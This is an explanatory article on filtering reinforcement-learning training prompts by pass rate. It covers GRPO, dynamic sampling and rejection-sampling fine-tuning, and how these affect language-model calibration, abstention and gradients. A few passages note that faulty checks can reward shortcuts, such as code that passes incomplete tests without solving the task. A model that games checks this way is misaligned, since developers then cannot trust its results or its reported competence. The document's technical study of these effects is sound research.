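# Filtering training prompts by difficulty and its effect on language model calibration

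## Pass rates, difficulty filters and calibration

Difficulty filtering is the practice of choosing training prompts for a language model by how often the model already answers them correctly. Developers use it late in training, after the model has learned from a large body of text, when they train it further on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known result or code with tests. They sample several answers to each prompt, count the correct ones, and commonly drop the prompts that the model always or never solves, to make training more efficient. Filtering may also change the model's confidence in its answers, or how readily it abstains when it has none. Few experiments vary the filter and then measure confidence, so much of the evidence is indirect.

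### Two ways of training on checked answers

Suppose a small model that only occasionally gets products like this right is given the prompt "What is 17 × 24?" The trainer samples eight answers, each with its working, and the final results are 408, 398, 418, 408, 384, 407, 398 and 468. Two of the eight, the 408s, are correct.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning keeps those two, discards the other six, and trains the model to imitate what remains, word by word. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) describe the method for school mathematics in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They sampled up to 100 solutions per question, dropped those with a wrong result or a faulty calculation, and kept one solution for each distinct list of equations. If one solution computes 17 × 24 as 340 + 68 and the other as 240 + 168, the method keeps both. They then fine-tuned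 a pretrained model on the selected solutions and the ones that came with the questions.

The method gives easier prompts more weight even without deliberate filtering. With eight samples per prompt, a prompt that the model solves nine times in ten yields about seven correct answers to train on, while one that it solves one time in ten yields fewer than one on average. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) describes the same bias toward simple questions. A prompt with no correct sample drops out of the data unless an original solution is kept, as it was by Yuan and colleagues. Removing duplicates can reduce the bias. Their 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model produced 53 correct solutions per question out of 100, of which only about five were distinct, while the 33-billion-parameter model produced 89 correct solutions, of which fewer than three were distinct.

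Which prompts remain in the training set depends on how the answers are selected. Only a check for correctness removes exactly the prompts that the model failed. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes selection by a reward model, a network trained to score answers. If the trainer takes the best answer for each prompt, every prompt stays in, including those whose best answer is poor. If the trainer takes the best answers overall, some prompts contribute several and others none. In Lambert's worked example of five prompts with four answers each, the top five answers include two from one prompt and none from another.

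In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the same check supplies a reward for each answer, and the wrong answers count too. A common algorithm for it is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced. The answers sampled for one prompt in one training step form a group, of size G. GRPO gives each answer an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

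A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the eight products have a mean reward of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each correct answer therefore gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token in the two correct answers and lowers the probability of tokens in the other six, in proportion to these numbers. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning does not penalise wrong answers. *DeepSeekMath* points out that this is true even of an online version, which draws fresh samples from the current model and reinforces all correct answers equally.

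Some trainers do not divide by the standard deviation. The advantages are then +0.75 and −0.25. Omitting the division makes a larger difference when the split between right and wrong answers is very uneven. A single correct answer in eight gets +2.65 with the division and +0.875 without it. Lambert explains that the division gives more weight to prompts on which nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. Some researchers consider this a bias to remove, though a rare success on a hard prompt may be exactly what a model should learn from.

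### Pass rates and the filters built on them

The pass rate of a prompt, p(x), is the probability that the current model answers it correctly in one sample. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hong and colleagues, 2025) defines it this way and estimates it, as most trainers do, by the share of correct answers in a group of samples. For 17 × 24, with two correct answers out of eight, the estimate is 0.25. The pass rate depends on the model, its stage of training and the sampling settings, as well as on the question. The estimate is coarse, because eight samples allow only nine possible values.

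A difficulty filter keeps a prompt only if its estimated pass rate lies within set bounds. A band filter has a lower and an upper bound, for instance 0.2 and 0.8. A one-sided filter drops only the easy prompts or only the hard ones. Bae and colleagues call band filters "balanced" and one-sided filters "skewed", and their example of a skewed filter keeps every prompt with a pass rate up to 0.6. Because the estimates are coarse, a filter can keep prompts whose true pass rate is outside the bounds and drop prompts whose true pass rate is inside them. For example, a 0.2–0.8 filter should drop a prompt with a true pass rate of 0.1, but with eight samples the model gives two or more correct answers 19% of the time, and the filter then keeps the prompt.

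An offline filter runs once, before training, and takes one pass over the data. Its pass rates become outdated as the model learns. By the middle of the run, the model may always solve a prompt that it solved three times in ten at the start. Some of the offline filters that Bae and colleagues tested took pass rates from a different, larger model. An online filter runs during training and uses the groups that the algorithm has to sample anyway. Bae and colleagues also refilled the batch after each rejection, so that every update used the same number of prompts.

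The best-known online filter is dynamic sampling, from *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe by ByteDance and Tsinghua University. It discards groups in which all answers are correct or all are wrong, and samples more prompts until the batch is full. These groups give GRPO nothing to learn from because every reward equals the group mean. Dynamic sampling is in effect the widest pass-rate band that excludes them, since it keeps every group with at least one correct and one wrong answer.

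*Where Groups Split* (Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) uses "dynamic sampling" for a different rule, which draws new answers to the same prompt, up to a cap, until the group contains both correct and incorrect answers. This rule often keeps a hard prompt in the batch, with a group pass rate that overstates the model's true pass rate on that prompt. The *DAPO* rule tends to replace such a prompt with an easier one. Here, the term means the *DAPO* rule.

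How often a group is unanimous follows from the pass rate alone. If the G answers are independent, all of them are correct with probability p^G and all of them are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G, so that

P(unanimous) = p^G + (1 − p)^G

For a prompt with p = 0.1 and G = 8, the first term is negligible and the second is 0.9^8 = 0.43. The model therefore fails all eight attempts 43% of the time, even though it can solve the prompt. The table gives the probability for other pass rates and group sizes. The probability is the same for p and 1 − p, so the row for 0.1 also holds for 0.9.

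| Pass rate | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 41% | 17% | 2.8% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 66% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 96% | 92% | 85% | 53% |

The group size is therefore part of the filter's definition. *DAPO* used 16 answers per prompt and *DeepSeekMath* used 64, so the same discard rule would remove very different prompts in the two set-ups. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025), which proposes drawing more samples for hard prompts instead, argues that dynamic sampling inevitably discards prompts with low pass rates and so limits training to prompts of medium difficulty. This is nearly right for pass rates around 0.01 but overstated for 0.1, where more than half the groups are kept even with eight samples.

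### Unsolved and unanswerable prompts

When all of a model's sampled answers to a prompt are wrong, the prompt may be unsolved or unanswerable, and a filter on pass rates cannot distinguish the two. For example, "What is the remainder when 7^100 is divided by 13?" is unsolved if a model misses it eight times out of eight, because the question has an answer, 9. "Mia buys some pencils at 40 cents each and pays with a five-euro note. How much change does she get?" is unanswerable because the number of pencils is missing, so no amount of sampling or training will produce the right sum.

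A prompt counts as unsolved when none of the sampled answers is correct, so its true pass rate may be zero or just small. To allow for this, Ellison and colleagues add half a success and half a failure to the counts before dividing, so that no correct answers in four attempts gives a pass rate of 0.5/5 = 0.1 instead of zero. The estimated probability that the next eight attempts all fail then falls from 100% to 43%.

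For unanswerable prompts, the pass rate depends on the answer key. If the key mistakenly contains a number, every response scores zero, including one that correctly points out that a fact is missing. If the key accepts that remark, the pass rate is how often the model makes it, and a filter will drop the prompt if the model never does. Declining to answer because the answer is unknown or does not exist is called abstention. It differs from refusing a harmful request, which models learn from other data. Abstention is the right response to an unanswerable prompt. It is also an honest response to an unsolved prompt, but a solution would be better.

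### Calibration and ranking

Calibration is agreement between confidence and the frequency of being correct. If a model attaches a confidence of 0.7 to a hundred answers and is well calibrated, about seventy of them are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each, and averages the gaps with weights for the number of answers in each bin:

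ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

The Brier score is the mean of (c − z)² over all answers, where c is the confidence and z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it doesn't require bins. Lower values are better for both the Brier score and the binned metric.

Neither measure isolates the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, so researchers also report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one correct and one incorrect answer are drawn at random, the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets won, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

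AUROC can be perfect even when ECE and the Brier score are poor. Suppose a model answers ten questions with confidences of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and so on down to 0.90, and only the four most confident answers are correct. Every correct answer ranks above every wrong one, so AUROC is 1. But all ten answers fall in the top bin, where average confidence is 0.945 and accuracy is 0.4, so ECE is 0.545. The Brier score is 0.51, which is worse than the 0.25 the model would get by giving every answer a confidence of 0.5.

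If a model instead gives all ten answers a confidence of 0.4, its confidence equals its accuracy and the ECE drops to zero, but AUROC falls to 0.5 because the scores no longer separate correct answers from incorrect ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses this constant report as its example of calibration without discrimination. The first model is more useful because someone could find the cut-off between 0.95 and 0.96 by checking a few answers, whereas adjusting a constant score can't rank the answers.

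*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model which inflates all its confidences by the same amount keeps the same AUROC. A training study that reported only AUROC would therefore not detect that a filter had made a model uniformly more confident, while one that reported only ECE could miss a filter that scrambled the confidence ranking but kept average confidence close to accuracy.

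### Confidence in an answer and confidence about a question

*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes answer-level confidence from question-level confidence. If a model is asked to multiply 17 by 24, its answer-level confidence is its estimate of how likely one particular output, such as 408, is to be correct. Its question-level confidence is an estimate, which it can make before it starts, of its expected accuracy over all the outputs it might produce. This expected accuracy is the pass rate.

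If a model's true pass rate on 17 × 24 is 0.25, the right question-level confidence is 0.25. The right answer-level confidence is close to 1 if the model has written 408 and close to 0 if it has written 398. Yang and colleagues define a Brier score for each kind of confidence and show that, on average, the two scores differ by the variance of correctness, p(1 − p). A model that reports 0.25 every time has a perfect question-level score of zero and an expected answer-level score of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875.

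In one of their tests, they forecast whether at least one of 64 attempts by the model Qwen3-8B would solve each of 500 competition-style mathematics problems. Using the correctness of a single answer as the forecast gave a mean squared error of 0.154. A simple probe, trained to predict pass rates from the model's internal activations, had an error of 0.013.

Difficulty filters select questions by pass rate, which is also what a model's question-level confidence should match. If pass rates were estimated exactly, keeping only questions between 0.2 and 0.8 would remove from training every question for which 0.05 or 0.95 was the right forecast. It is less clear whether this does any harm, because training with a plain correctness reward doesn't require the model to make a forecast. The removed questions would teach question-level confidence only if training included a target for it, or if it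 changed as a by-product of learning to solve problems.

The kind of confidence an experiment measures depends on when the model states it. *CALIBER* (2026) compares confidence stated before reasoning with confidence stated afterwards. After reasoning, the model can base its confidence on its working and answer as well as the question, which is all it has beforehand.

### Stated confidence and token probability

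Researchers also measure a model's confidence in different ways. They can ask the model to state it, as in "85%" or "fairly sure". They can use the probability that the model assigned to the tokens of its answer. Or they can sample repeatedly and count how often the answers agree. In the running example, the correct answer 408 and the wrong answer 398 each appear in two of the eight samples.

Token probability is the hardest of these to interpret. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, list the obstacles: different strings can express the same answer, so "408" and "four hundred and eight" split its probability; decoding settings and training on human preferences distort the probabilities; and the space of possible outputs is too large to sum over. Long reasoning adds another difficulty, because after a page of working that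 arrives at 398, the token "398" is nearly certain whether or not the working is sound.

*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) compares stated confidence with token probability on identical answers. It cautions that ECE treats a score as a probability of being correct, which a token score need not be. It also measures the token score in several contexts, such as after the word "Guess:", and counts how often the context changes which signal does better. A finding about one signal is therefore weak evidence about the other. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) measures token-based, numerical, worded and sampling-based confidence side by side.

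GRPO and rejection-sampling fine-tuning directly raise the token probabilities of correct answers. They only indirectly affect the confidence percentage a model states, unless the outputs it is trained on include one.

### What a filter might change

Filtering prompts by difficulty may affect the model's confidence, because it changes which answers training reinforces and which it discourages. Either change could alter ECE, AUROC or both, whether measured per answer or per question.

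Filtering could change how often a model abstains even if its confidence stays the same. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty for wrong answers on three question sets and found that the models' stated confidence, and its calibration, stayed much the same. The models still failed to abstain when abstaining would have improved their scores. The paper concludes that the confidence signal existed but the models did not use it in their decisions. A filter that removes unsolved prompts removes cases where "I don't know" would have been a reasonable reply, although a reward for correctness alone scores that reply no higher than a wrong answer.

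The remaining effect is on evaluators, meaning anything that judges whether an output is good, including verifiers, reward models, language models acting as judges, and a model's own reports of its confidence. An evaluator that learns from examples also learns their base rate, the share that is correct. If half the prompts in a pool have a pass rate of 0.95 and half have a pass rate of 0.5, 72.5% of answers across the pool are correct. A filter that keeps only prompts with pass rates between 0.2 and 0.8 lowers that share to 50%, and an evaluator trained on the filtered set would underestimate the share of correct answers in the full pool. If correct answers looked the same in both sets, and wrong answers did too, only the base rate would differ, which statisticians call prior shift. Filtering seldom changes only the base rate, since the answers to the easy prompts it removes are likely to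 differ in length and style from the answers to the prompts it keeps.

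## Which prompts training recipes drop

Whether a filter raises or lowers the base rate of correct answers depends on which prompts it removes. In a pool where a third of the prompts have a pass rate of 0, a third 0.5 and a third 1, half of all sampled answers are correct. Dropping the always-solved prompts lowers that share to 25%, dropping the never-solved ones raises it to 75%, and dropping both leaves it at 50%. Most published recipes remove prompts at both ends, but they seldom cut the two ends equally.

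### Published thresholds

Six recent projects disclose enough to compare. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao et al., 2025) introduces GURU, a training set that covers mathematics, code, science, logic, program simulation and tables. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer et al., 2026) describes a small reasoning model from Zyphra. *VeriGraph* (Jin, Yang et al., 2026) trains agents for data analysis, and *SlimSearcher* (Xie, Wang et al., 2026) trains them for web research. These agents use tools to work through a task in many steps. *SPARQ* (Havrilla, Hughes et al., 2025) uses one model to write new mathematics problems and another to solve them. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (Labiad, Kowalski et al., 2026) trains a small model to write hints for a larger one.

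| Recipe | Attempts per prompt | Who makes them | Prompts kept | End cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | 16 by each of two models | A weak and a strong outside model | Weak model below 15/16; strong model above 0 and no worse than the weak one | Both |
| Washbourne and colleagues | 16 during training | The model in training | Pass rate of 0.75 or less at the start; mixed groups during training | Easy between stages, both within them |
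| Jin and colleagues | 8 | The model after fine-tuning | 0.1 to 0.8 | Both, the easy end slightly more |
| Xie and colleagues | 4 | The agent's base set-up | Above 0 and below 1 | Both |
| Havrilla and colleagues | 16 | The model to be trained | 0.1 to 0.9 | Both by rule, mostly hard in practice |
| Labiad and colleagues | 128 | The larger model, which stays fixed | Below 5% | Easy |

The effect of the bounds depends on the number of attempts per prompt. With eight attempts, the 0.1–0.8 band of Jin and colleagues keeps prompts with one to six correct answers and drops those with zero, seven or eight. If every count from zero to eight were equally common, the filter would lower the average pass rate from 50% to 44%. Xie and colleagues set the widest possible bounds, removing only queries the model answers correctly every time or never. But they run each query only four times, so chance removes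 most queries with a true pass rate of 0.1 or 0.9. They apply this filter before rejection-sampling fine-tuning, so it also determines which questions the model is fine-tuned on.

A filter's effect on the base rate of correct answers depends on the prompt pool as much as on the filter's bounds. Havrilla and colleagues use a symmetric band, but their model could not solve the vast majority of the generated problems even once in 16 attempts. On average, about 80,000 of the 320,000 problems passed the filter. These yielded around 500,000 correct solutions, which implies an average pass rate near 40%, well above that of the unfiltered pool. The two-sided filter therefore raised the base rate, though the same bounds would lower it on a pool of school arithmetic.

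Cheng and colleagues compare two models to find prompts that are difficult but learnable. Their weak model is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and their strong one is a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. They keep a prompt that the weak model fails 16 times if the strong model solves it at least once, so the filter retains many prompts that a one-model rule would discard as too hard. For mathematics, they also drop easy prompts, meaning those that the strong model solves at least 75% of the time if its solve rate exceeds the weak model's by 6/16 or less. For science, they require a difference of at least 0.5. This removes both hard and easy prompts, since the strong model must solve a prompt at least half the time and the weak model at most half the time.

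The science rule removed 89% of the prompts left after earlier cleaning, reducing them from 31,700 to 3,600. The filter removed 54% of the mathematics prompts and 24% of the code prompts. Across all six domains, 91,900 of 209,600 prompts remained. The filter was therefore stricter in some subjects than in others, and any effect on a trained model's confidence could also vary by subject. Cheng and colleagues also train Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on this data, so the pass rates used for filtering are not those of the models being trained.

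For ZAYA1-8B, filtering continued throughout training. The first reinforcement-learning stage used 84,604 prompts, most with pass rates far below the 0.75 limit. Between the main stages, Washbourne and colleagues graded their data again with the current model, first in its instruction mode and then in its reasoning mode, and removed the easiest prompts. The second pass had a lower limit on response length than training did, which makes some prompts look harder than they are. Because these passes removed only easy prompts, this error keeps some prompts that would otherwise have been removed.

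When prompts are filtered only once, the model's pass rate on them rises as it improves. Filtering again during training removes the prompts that have become easy, which holds down the share of correct answers in the training data. One stage of the ZAYA1-8B recipe has much the same effect, using 400 puzzle generators with adjustable difficulty. Each generator started at the level where the model succeeded about half the time. The trainer raised the difficulty when the model solved more than 70% of a group and lowered it when the model solved none.

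Within the stages, Washbourne and colleagues used dynamic sampling, which they credit to *DAPO*, with groups of 16. This also removes prompts at the hard end, which the refiltering does not. Labiad and colleagues decided against dynamic sampling because scoring the hints for a single problem already took 1,024 answers from the larger model, and discarding the problem after that would have wasted them. Unlike most filters, their offline filter favors hard problems. It keeps those that the larger model solved at most six times in 128, including those it never solved.

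### What the never-solved prompts contain

A model can solve some of the prompts that have no correct answer in the sample if it is sampled more. Labiad and colleagues measured how many while building a test set. They sampled 128 answers from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to each problem in DeepMath-103k, a collection of difficult mathematics problems, and reserved 1,000 problems on which every answer was wrong. Then they drew 1,280 new answers per problem from the same model. The pass@128, the chance that at least one of 128 samples is correct, averaged 19.5% over the set, so a second round of 128 samples would be expected to solve nearly one in five of the problems that the first round failed to solve.

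Labiad and colleagues attribute this to the filter's reliance on a finite sample. The same thing happened on MATH, an older set of competition problems. For each of five Qwen2.5 models, they selected the problems that the model had failed in all 100 attempts. When they sampled again on those problems, pass@50 was between 11% and 18%.

The exact pass@128 is uncertain because Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct judged its own answers against the reference answers. It marked only 0.23% of single attempts on the 1,000 problems correct, so the estimate is sensitive to very rare grading mistakes. If it wrongly accepted one wrong answer in 500, pass@128 would be about 23% even if no problem were solvable. But judge error is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Hints written for the right problem raised pass@128 to 39.2%, while the same hints shuffled among the problems gave 23.9%, and random grading mistakes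 would not depend on whether a hint was relevant. Llama-3.3-70B, a model from another family, was also right on 6.2% of single attempts at the same problems.

Filters in ordinary use take far fewer samples, so they must mislabel more prompts. A prompt with a 1% pass rate usually fails 16 attempts in a row, yet it has a 72% chance of being solved at least once in 128 attempts. Jin and colleagues nevertheless include the label "unsolvable" in their instructions to a language model that grades difficulty, based on eight attempts and the depth of reasoning required. Eight attempts are too few to show that a prompt is unsolvable, so anyone who reused such labels to teach a model when to abstain would risk teaching it to give up on questions it can sometimes answer.

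Other never-solved prompts have a wrong answer key. The best evidence comes from Havrilla and colleagues, who asked a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-flash, to solve their generated problems independently. They counted a problem as valid if Gemini's final answer matched the intended one. Validity rose strongly with the solve rate of the model to be trained, so harder problems were more likely to be faulty. This is expected because a wrong key causes correct solutions to be graded as failures.

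The size of the relationship is less certain. Gemini also makes mistakes, presumably more often on hard problems, and each mistake counts as a fault in the problem. A language model, Gemma-2-27b-it, wrote the problems with no outside source for the answers, so they probably have faults more often than competition problems with published solutions. Training on the harder problems improved accuracy despite the noise.

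Preferring hard problems can even increase the number of faulty ones. In one version of their method, Havrilla and colleagues repeatedly chose the problems with the lowest non-zero solve rates as templates for new ones. This version did worse than one that always started from the original problems. They suggest that faulty problems look difficult and so became templates for more faulty problems.

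Cheng and colleagues use their strong model to look for wrong answer keys at both ends of the difficulty scale. If it fails all 16 attempts at a prompt, they treat the prompt as potentially noisy, meaning that the question may be ambiguous, have a wrong label, or require extreme numerical precision or outside tools. Failure by a stronger model is better evidence of a fault than failure by the model in training, but a strong model that solves a prompt 5% of the time would still fail all 16 attempts 44% of the time.

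They also drop any prompt on which the weak model does better than the strong one. When they inspected such prompts, they found that the answer keys were often wrong, and they suspect that the weak model had memorised the wrong answers from earlier training data. A wrong key can therefore produce a high pass rate as well as a low one. The rule can also discard sound prompts, because it requires no minimum lead. If both models had a 50% chance of solving a prompt, chance alone would put the weak model ahead in 43% of comparisons.

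Grading rules and length limits also cause failures. Labiad and colleagues chose a language-model judge because answer-matching programs can reject correct answers written in an unfamiliar form. Washbourne and colleagues found that some prompts were effectively impossible within their response token limit. Both kinds of prompt are answerable, and a better matching program or a longer limit would change their pass rates without any change to the model.

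Some checks can find faulty prompts more directly than waiting for the model to fail. Before measuring difficulty, Cheng and colleagues removed coding tasks whose reference solution failed the task's own tests. This check identifies broken tasks at any pass rate and keeps difficult but sound ones. A pass-rate filter discards valid prompts the model failed to solve along with unanswerable and wrongly graded ones, and none of the six projects reports the proportion of each.

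### Reasons for filtering

There is nonetheless a strong case for filtering, first because it saves computation. In the first stage of ZAYA1-8B's reinforcement learning, the median response was about 17,600 tokens long. A group of 16 such responses takes about 280,000 tokens, which are wasted if all 16 receive the same reward. Dynamic sampling keeps such groups out of the update, but only after they have been generated. An offline filter avoids generating them repeatedly, though it requires an initial round of generating and grading answers. For GURU, with two models making 16 attempts each at 209,600 prompts, that round comes to about 6.7 million answers.

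Label noise is the usual reason for dropping the hardest prompts. Xie and colleagues exclude impossible tasks because they might introduce noise, and Havrilla and colleagues set a lower bound partly to remove problems with errors in the intended solution. These errors matter most when a model occasionally gives an answer that matches an incorrect answer key. Training then rewards the wrong answer and penalises correct ones, which is worse than not training on the problem at all. An evaluator trained on the same labels would be trained directly to treat the wrong answer as correct.

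Faulty checks can also reward shortcuts, such as code that passes an incomplete set of tests without solving the task. Difficulty filtering only partly solves this problem, because as the model learns a shortcut, its pass rate rises through the range that filters are designed to keep. The filter removes the prompt only once the shortcut works nearly every time.

Washbourne and colleagues report that small errors in the checks become more harmful as a model nears the limit of what its training data can teach, where they can dominate what is left to learn. Dynamic sampling could make this worse. Suppose a model always solves 980 of 1,000 prompts, and the other 20 have unreliable checks that accept some of its answers and reject others. Only those 20 produce groups with both accepted and rejected answers, so the *DAPO* rule would fill every batch with them. The model would then train on rewards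 that are only weakly related to correctness, which are a poor basis for learning how confident to be. When ZAYA1-8B stopped improving, its developers could typically trace the plateau to prompts that were too easy or too hard, or to faults in the data and checks that made a shortcut easier than reasoning.

None of these reasons concerns confidence, and neither do the projects' main results. Cheng and colleagues report accuracy on 17 reasoning tasks and the share of problems solved within a given number of attempts, a measure that Labiad and colleagues also rely on. Xie and colleagues measure accuracy, tool calls and tokens. Jin and colleagues report a "grounding rate", the share of claims in an answer that the agent's recorded evidence supports. This is the closest of these measures to trustworthiness, but an agent can cite good evidence and still be overconfident. A model could improve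 on all of these measures while its calibration got worse.

Most of the designs would not isolate the filter's effect in any case. Washbourne and colleagues compare ZAYA1-8B before and after all of its reinforcement learning, during which the data, rewards and difficulty all changed. Havrilla and colleagues varied difficulty alone, training on equal-sized sets whose average solve rate ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, and tested the resulting models for accuracy on mathematics problems. Also asking those models for their confidence would have directly tested how the filter affects calibration.

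## What dropping prompts does to the training gradient

With a plain correctness reward, a group of sampled answers that are all correct or all wrong adds nothing to a GRPO update, so a filter that removes only such groups should not affect the model's confidence. Real training recipes often don't meet these conditions. The update equations also describe only how the filter changes the direction and size of an update, so we can't tell from them how well calibrated the trained model will be.

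### Why a unanimous group has no reward gradient

For each sampled answer, GRPO computes the gradient of the answer's log-probability, which is the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to make that answer more likely. It multiplies each gradient by the answer's advantage and averages over the group. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for rewards of 0 and 1 this average is exactly

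g = σ · (s₊ − s₋), where σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

Here k is the number of correct answers, s₊ is the average gradient of the correct answers and s₋ is that of the wrong ones. They call this the group-standard-deviation identity because σ is also the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Each correct answer has the advantage (1 − k/G)/σ, and each wrong one has −(k/G)/σ. Multiplying each answer's gradient by its advantage and averaging over all G answers gives s₊ − s₋ times k(G − k)/(G²σ). Since k(G − k) equals G²σ², that factor is σ.

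For 17 × 24, with two correct answers out of eight, the update moves the model towards the two correct answers and away from the six wrong ones with strength σ = 0.433. If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, k(G − k) is zero and so is the update. If the trainer doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the strength is σ² instead, which is 0.1875 in this example and still zero when all the answers get the same reward. GRPO also clips its updates to limit how far one step can change a token's probability, but *PowerAtlas* (2026) proves that the clipped and unclipped terms are both zero when the rewards are identical.

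Dropping unanimous groups therefore mainly rescales the step. Bay and Yearick calculate that with G = 8, about 44% of groups would be unanimous on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with known pass rates for Llama-3.1-8B. Dropping 44 of 100 groups and averaging over the other 56 increases the reward gradient by a factor of 1.79 without changing its direction. Adam, the usual optimiser, divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, which cancels much of a steady increase. In recipes that average over tokens instead of groups, the factor depends on the length of the dropped answers but is still the same for every remaining prompt.

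This neutrality applies only to one group at one step. Dropping a prompt permanently can change later gradients, because its later groups might be mixed. A prompt with a pass rate of 0.05 fails eight attempts in a row 66% of the time. If an offline filter then removes it, training loses every success the model would have found later. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) remove prompts with a pass rate of 0 or 1 before training. At the start of each later stage, they also remove prompts that the model always solved in the previous stage. If the model later forgot how to solve one of these prompts, the remaining training would not correct it directly.

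Dropping prompts whose answers are all correct or all wrong is neutral only if the trainer also subtracts the group's mean reward. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested REINFORCE without this subtraction, using rewards of +1 and −1. Training then reinforces every answer in an all-correct group and suppresses every answer in an all-wrong group. Dropping both kinds of group raised average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks from 53.9% to 56.4% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 24.2% to 28.5% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. GRPO scored 56.3% and 28.4%. Xiong and colleagues conclude that most of GRPO's lead over REINFORCE comes from ignoring prompts on which every answer is wrong.

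Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hard Prompts*, argue that dynamic sampling distorts GRPO too, by penalising wrong answers to hard prompts more heavily. They prove that the average penalty per wrong answer rises by a factor of 1/(1 − (1 − p)^(G−1)), which is 1.92 for p = 0.1 and G = 8, while the average bonus per correct answer hardly changes. The theorem is correct, but their interpretation is doubtful. The average penalty rises because dynamic sampling drops all-wrong groups, whose answers have a penalty of zero. The penalty on each remaining answer is unchanged, and the advantages in each remaining group still sum to zero.

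As a remedy, Gan and colleagues double the advantage of correct answers when fewer than half the group is correct. This raised average accuracy by about five points over the best alternative on two Qwen3 models. The result suggests that rare successes should get more weight, but it doesn't show that dropping unanimous groups had caused the problem.

### How much each prompt counts

Averaging the identity over many possible groups gives a prompt's effective weight, which is the factor that multiplies the contrast between its correct and wrong answers. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026) gives this weight for large groups as p(1 − p) without division by the standard deviation and √(p(1 − p)) with it. The weight is lower for small groups. The last column of the table shows the exact average of σ over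 groups of eight. Each row also holds if p is replaced by 1 − p.

| Pass rate | No division | Division, large groups | Division, G = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 0.05 | 0.048 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.10 | 0.026 |

Both rules favour prompts of medium difficulty, so GRPO already contains a soft difficulty filter, which the division weakens. Without division, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.5 counts 5.3 times as much as one with a pass rate of 0.05. With division, the ratio is 2.3 for large groups and 3.9 for groups of eight, because most groups of eight for the harder prompt contain no correct answer. Bay and Yearick calculate that the harder prompt needs 69 answers per group to reach 95% of its large-group weight.

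In one analysis of Big-Math, prompts with pass rates below 0.1 or above 0.9 receive 13.9% of the total weight without division and 24.7% with it, assuming large groups. In a simulated run with groups of eight, the shares were 14.3% and 17.0%. The simulation used 6,000 artificial prompts with one parameter each, so unlike in a language model, learning on one prompt could not help or harm another.

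The weights also determine what the algorithm maximises. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that training without dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards maximises the average pass rate, while GRPO approximately maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p, where p is a prompt's pass rate. The slope of that function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 4.6 at a pass rate of 0.05 and 2 at 0.5, so a small gain counts about 2.3 times as much on the harder prompt. Both objectives are highest when the pass rate is 1 on every prompt, and neither has a term for matching confidence to accuracy. Changing the weights therefore changes which prompts the model becomes surer about first, but training still pushes it towards certainty on all of them.

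### Learning from groups with no success

Heckel and colleagues propose weights that favour hard prompts. One of their rules, Linear-R, divides the centred reward by the pass rate instead of the standard deviation. With two correct answers in eight, each correct answer then gets +3 and each wrong one −1. A wrong answer gets −1 at every pass rate, including zero, so an all-wrong group now has a gradient and dropping it changes the update. Another rule, Plateau-R, keeps GRPO's weight for pass rates of at least 0.5 and holds it constant at 1/2 below that. *MCPO* (2026) does roughly the reverse, keeping GRPO's weight up to 0.5 and holding it constant above that.

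Heckel and colleagues first tested their rules on a Qwen2.5-3B base model that initially scored about 0.025 on arithmetic puzzles. Training with their asymmetric rules raised the score to about 0.80, compared with 0.74 for GRPO. When they set the weight of all-wrong groups to zero in Plateau-R, training was less stable and accuracy was lower, though still above GRPO's. The rules gave no clear benefit on two models that were already competent at mathematics.

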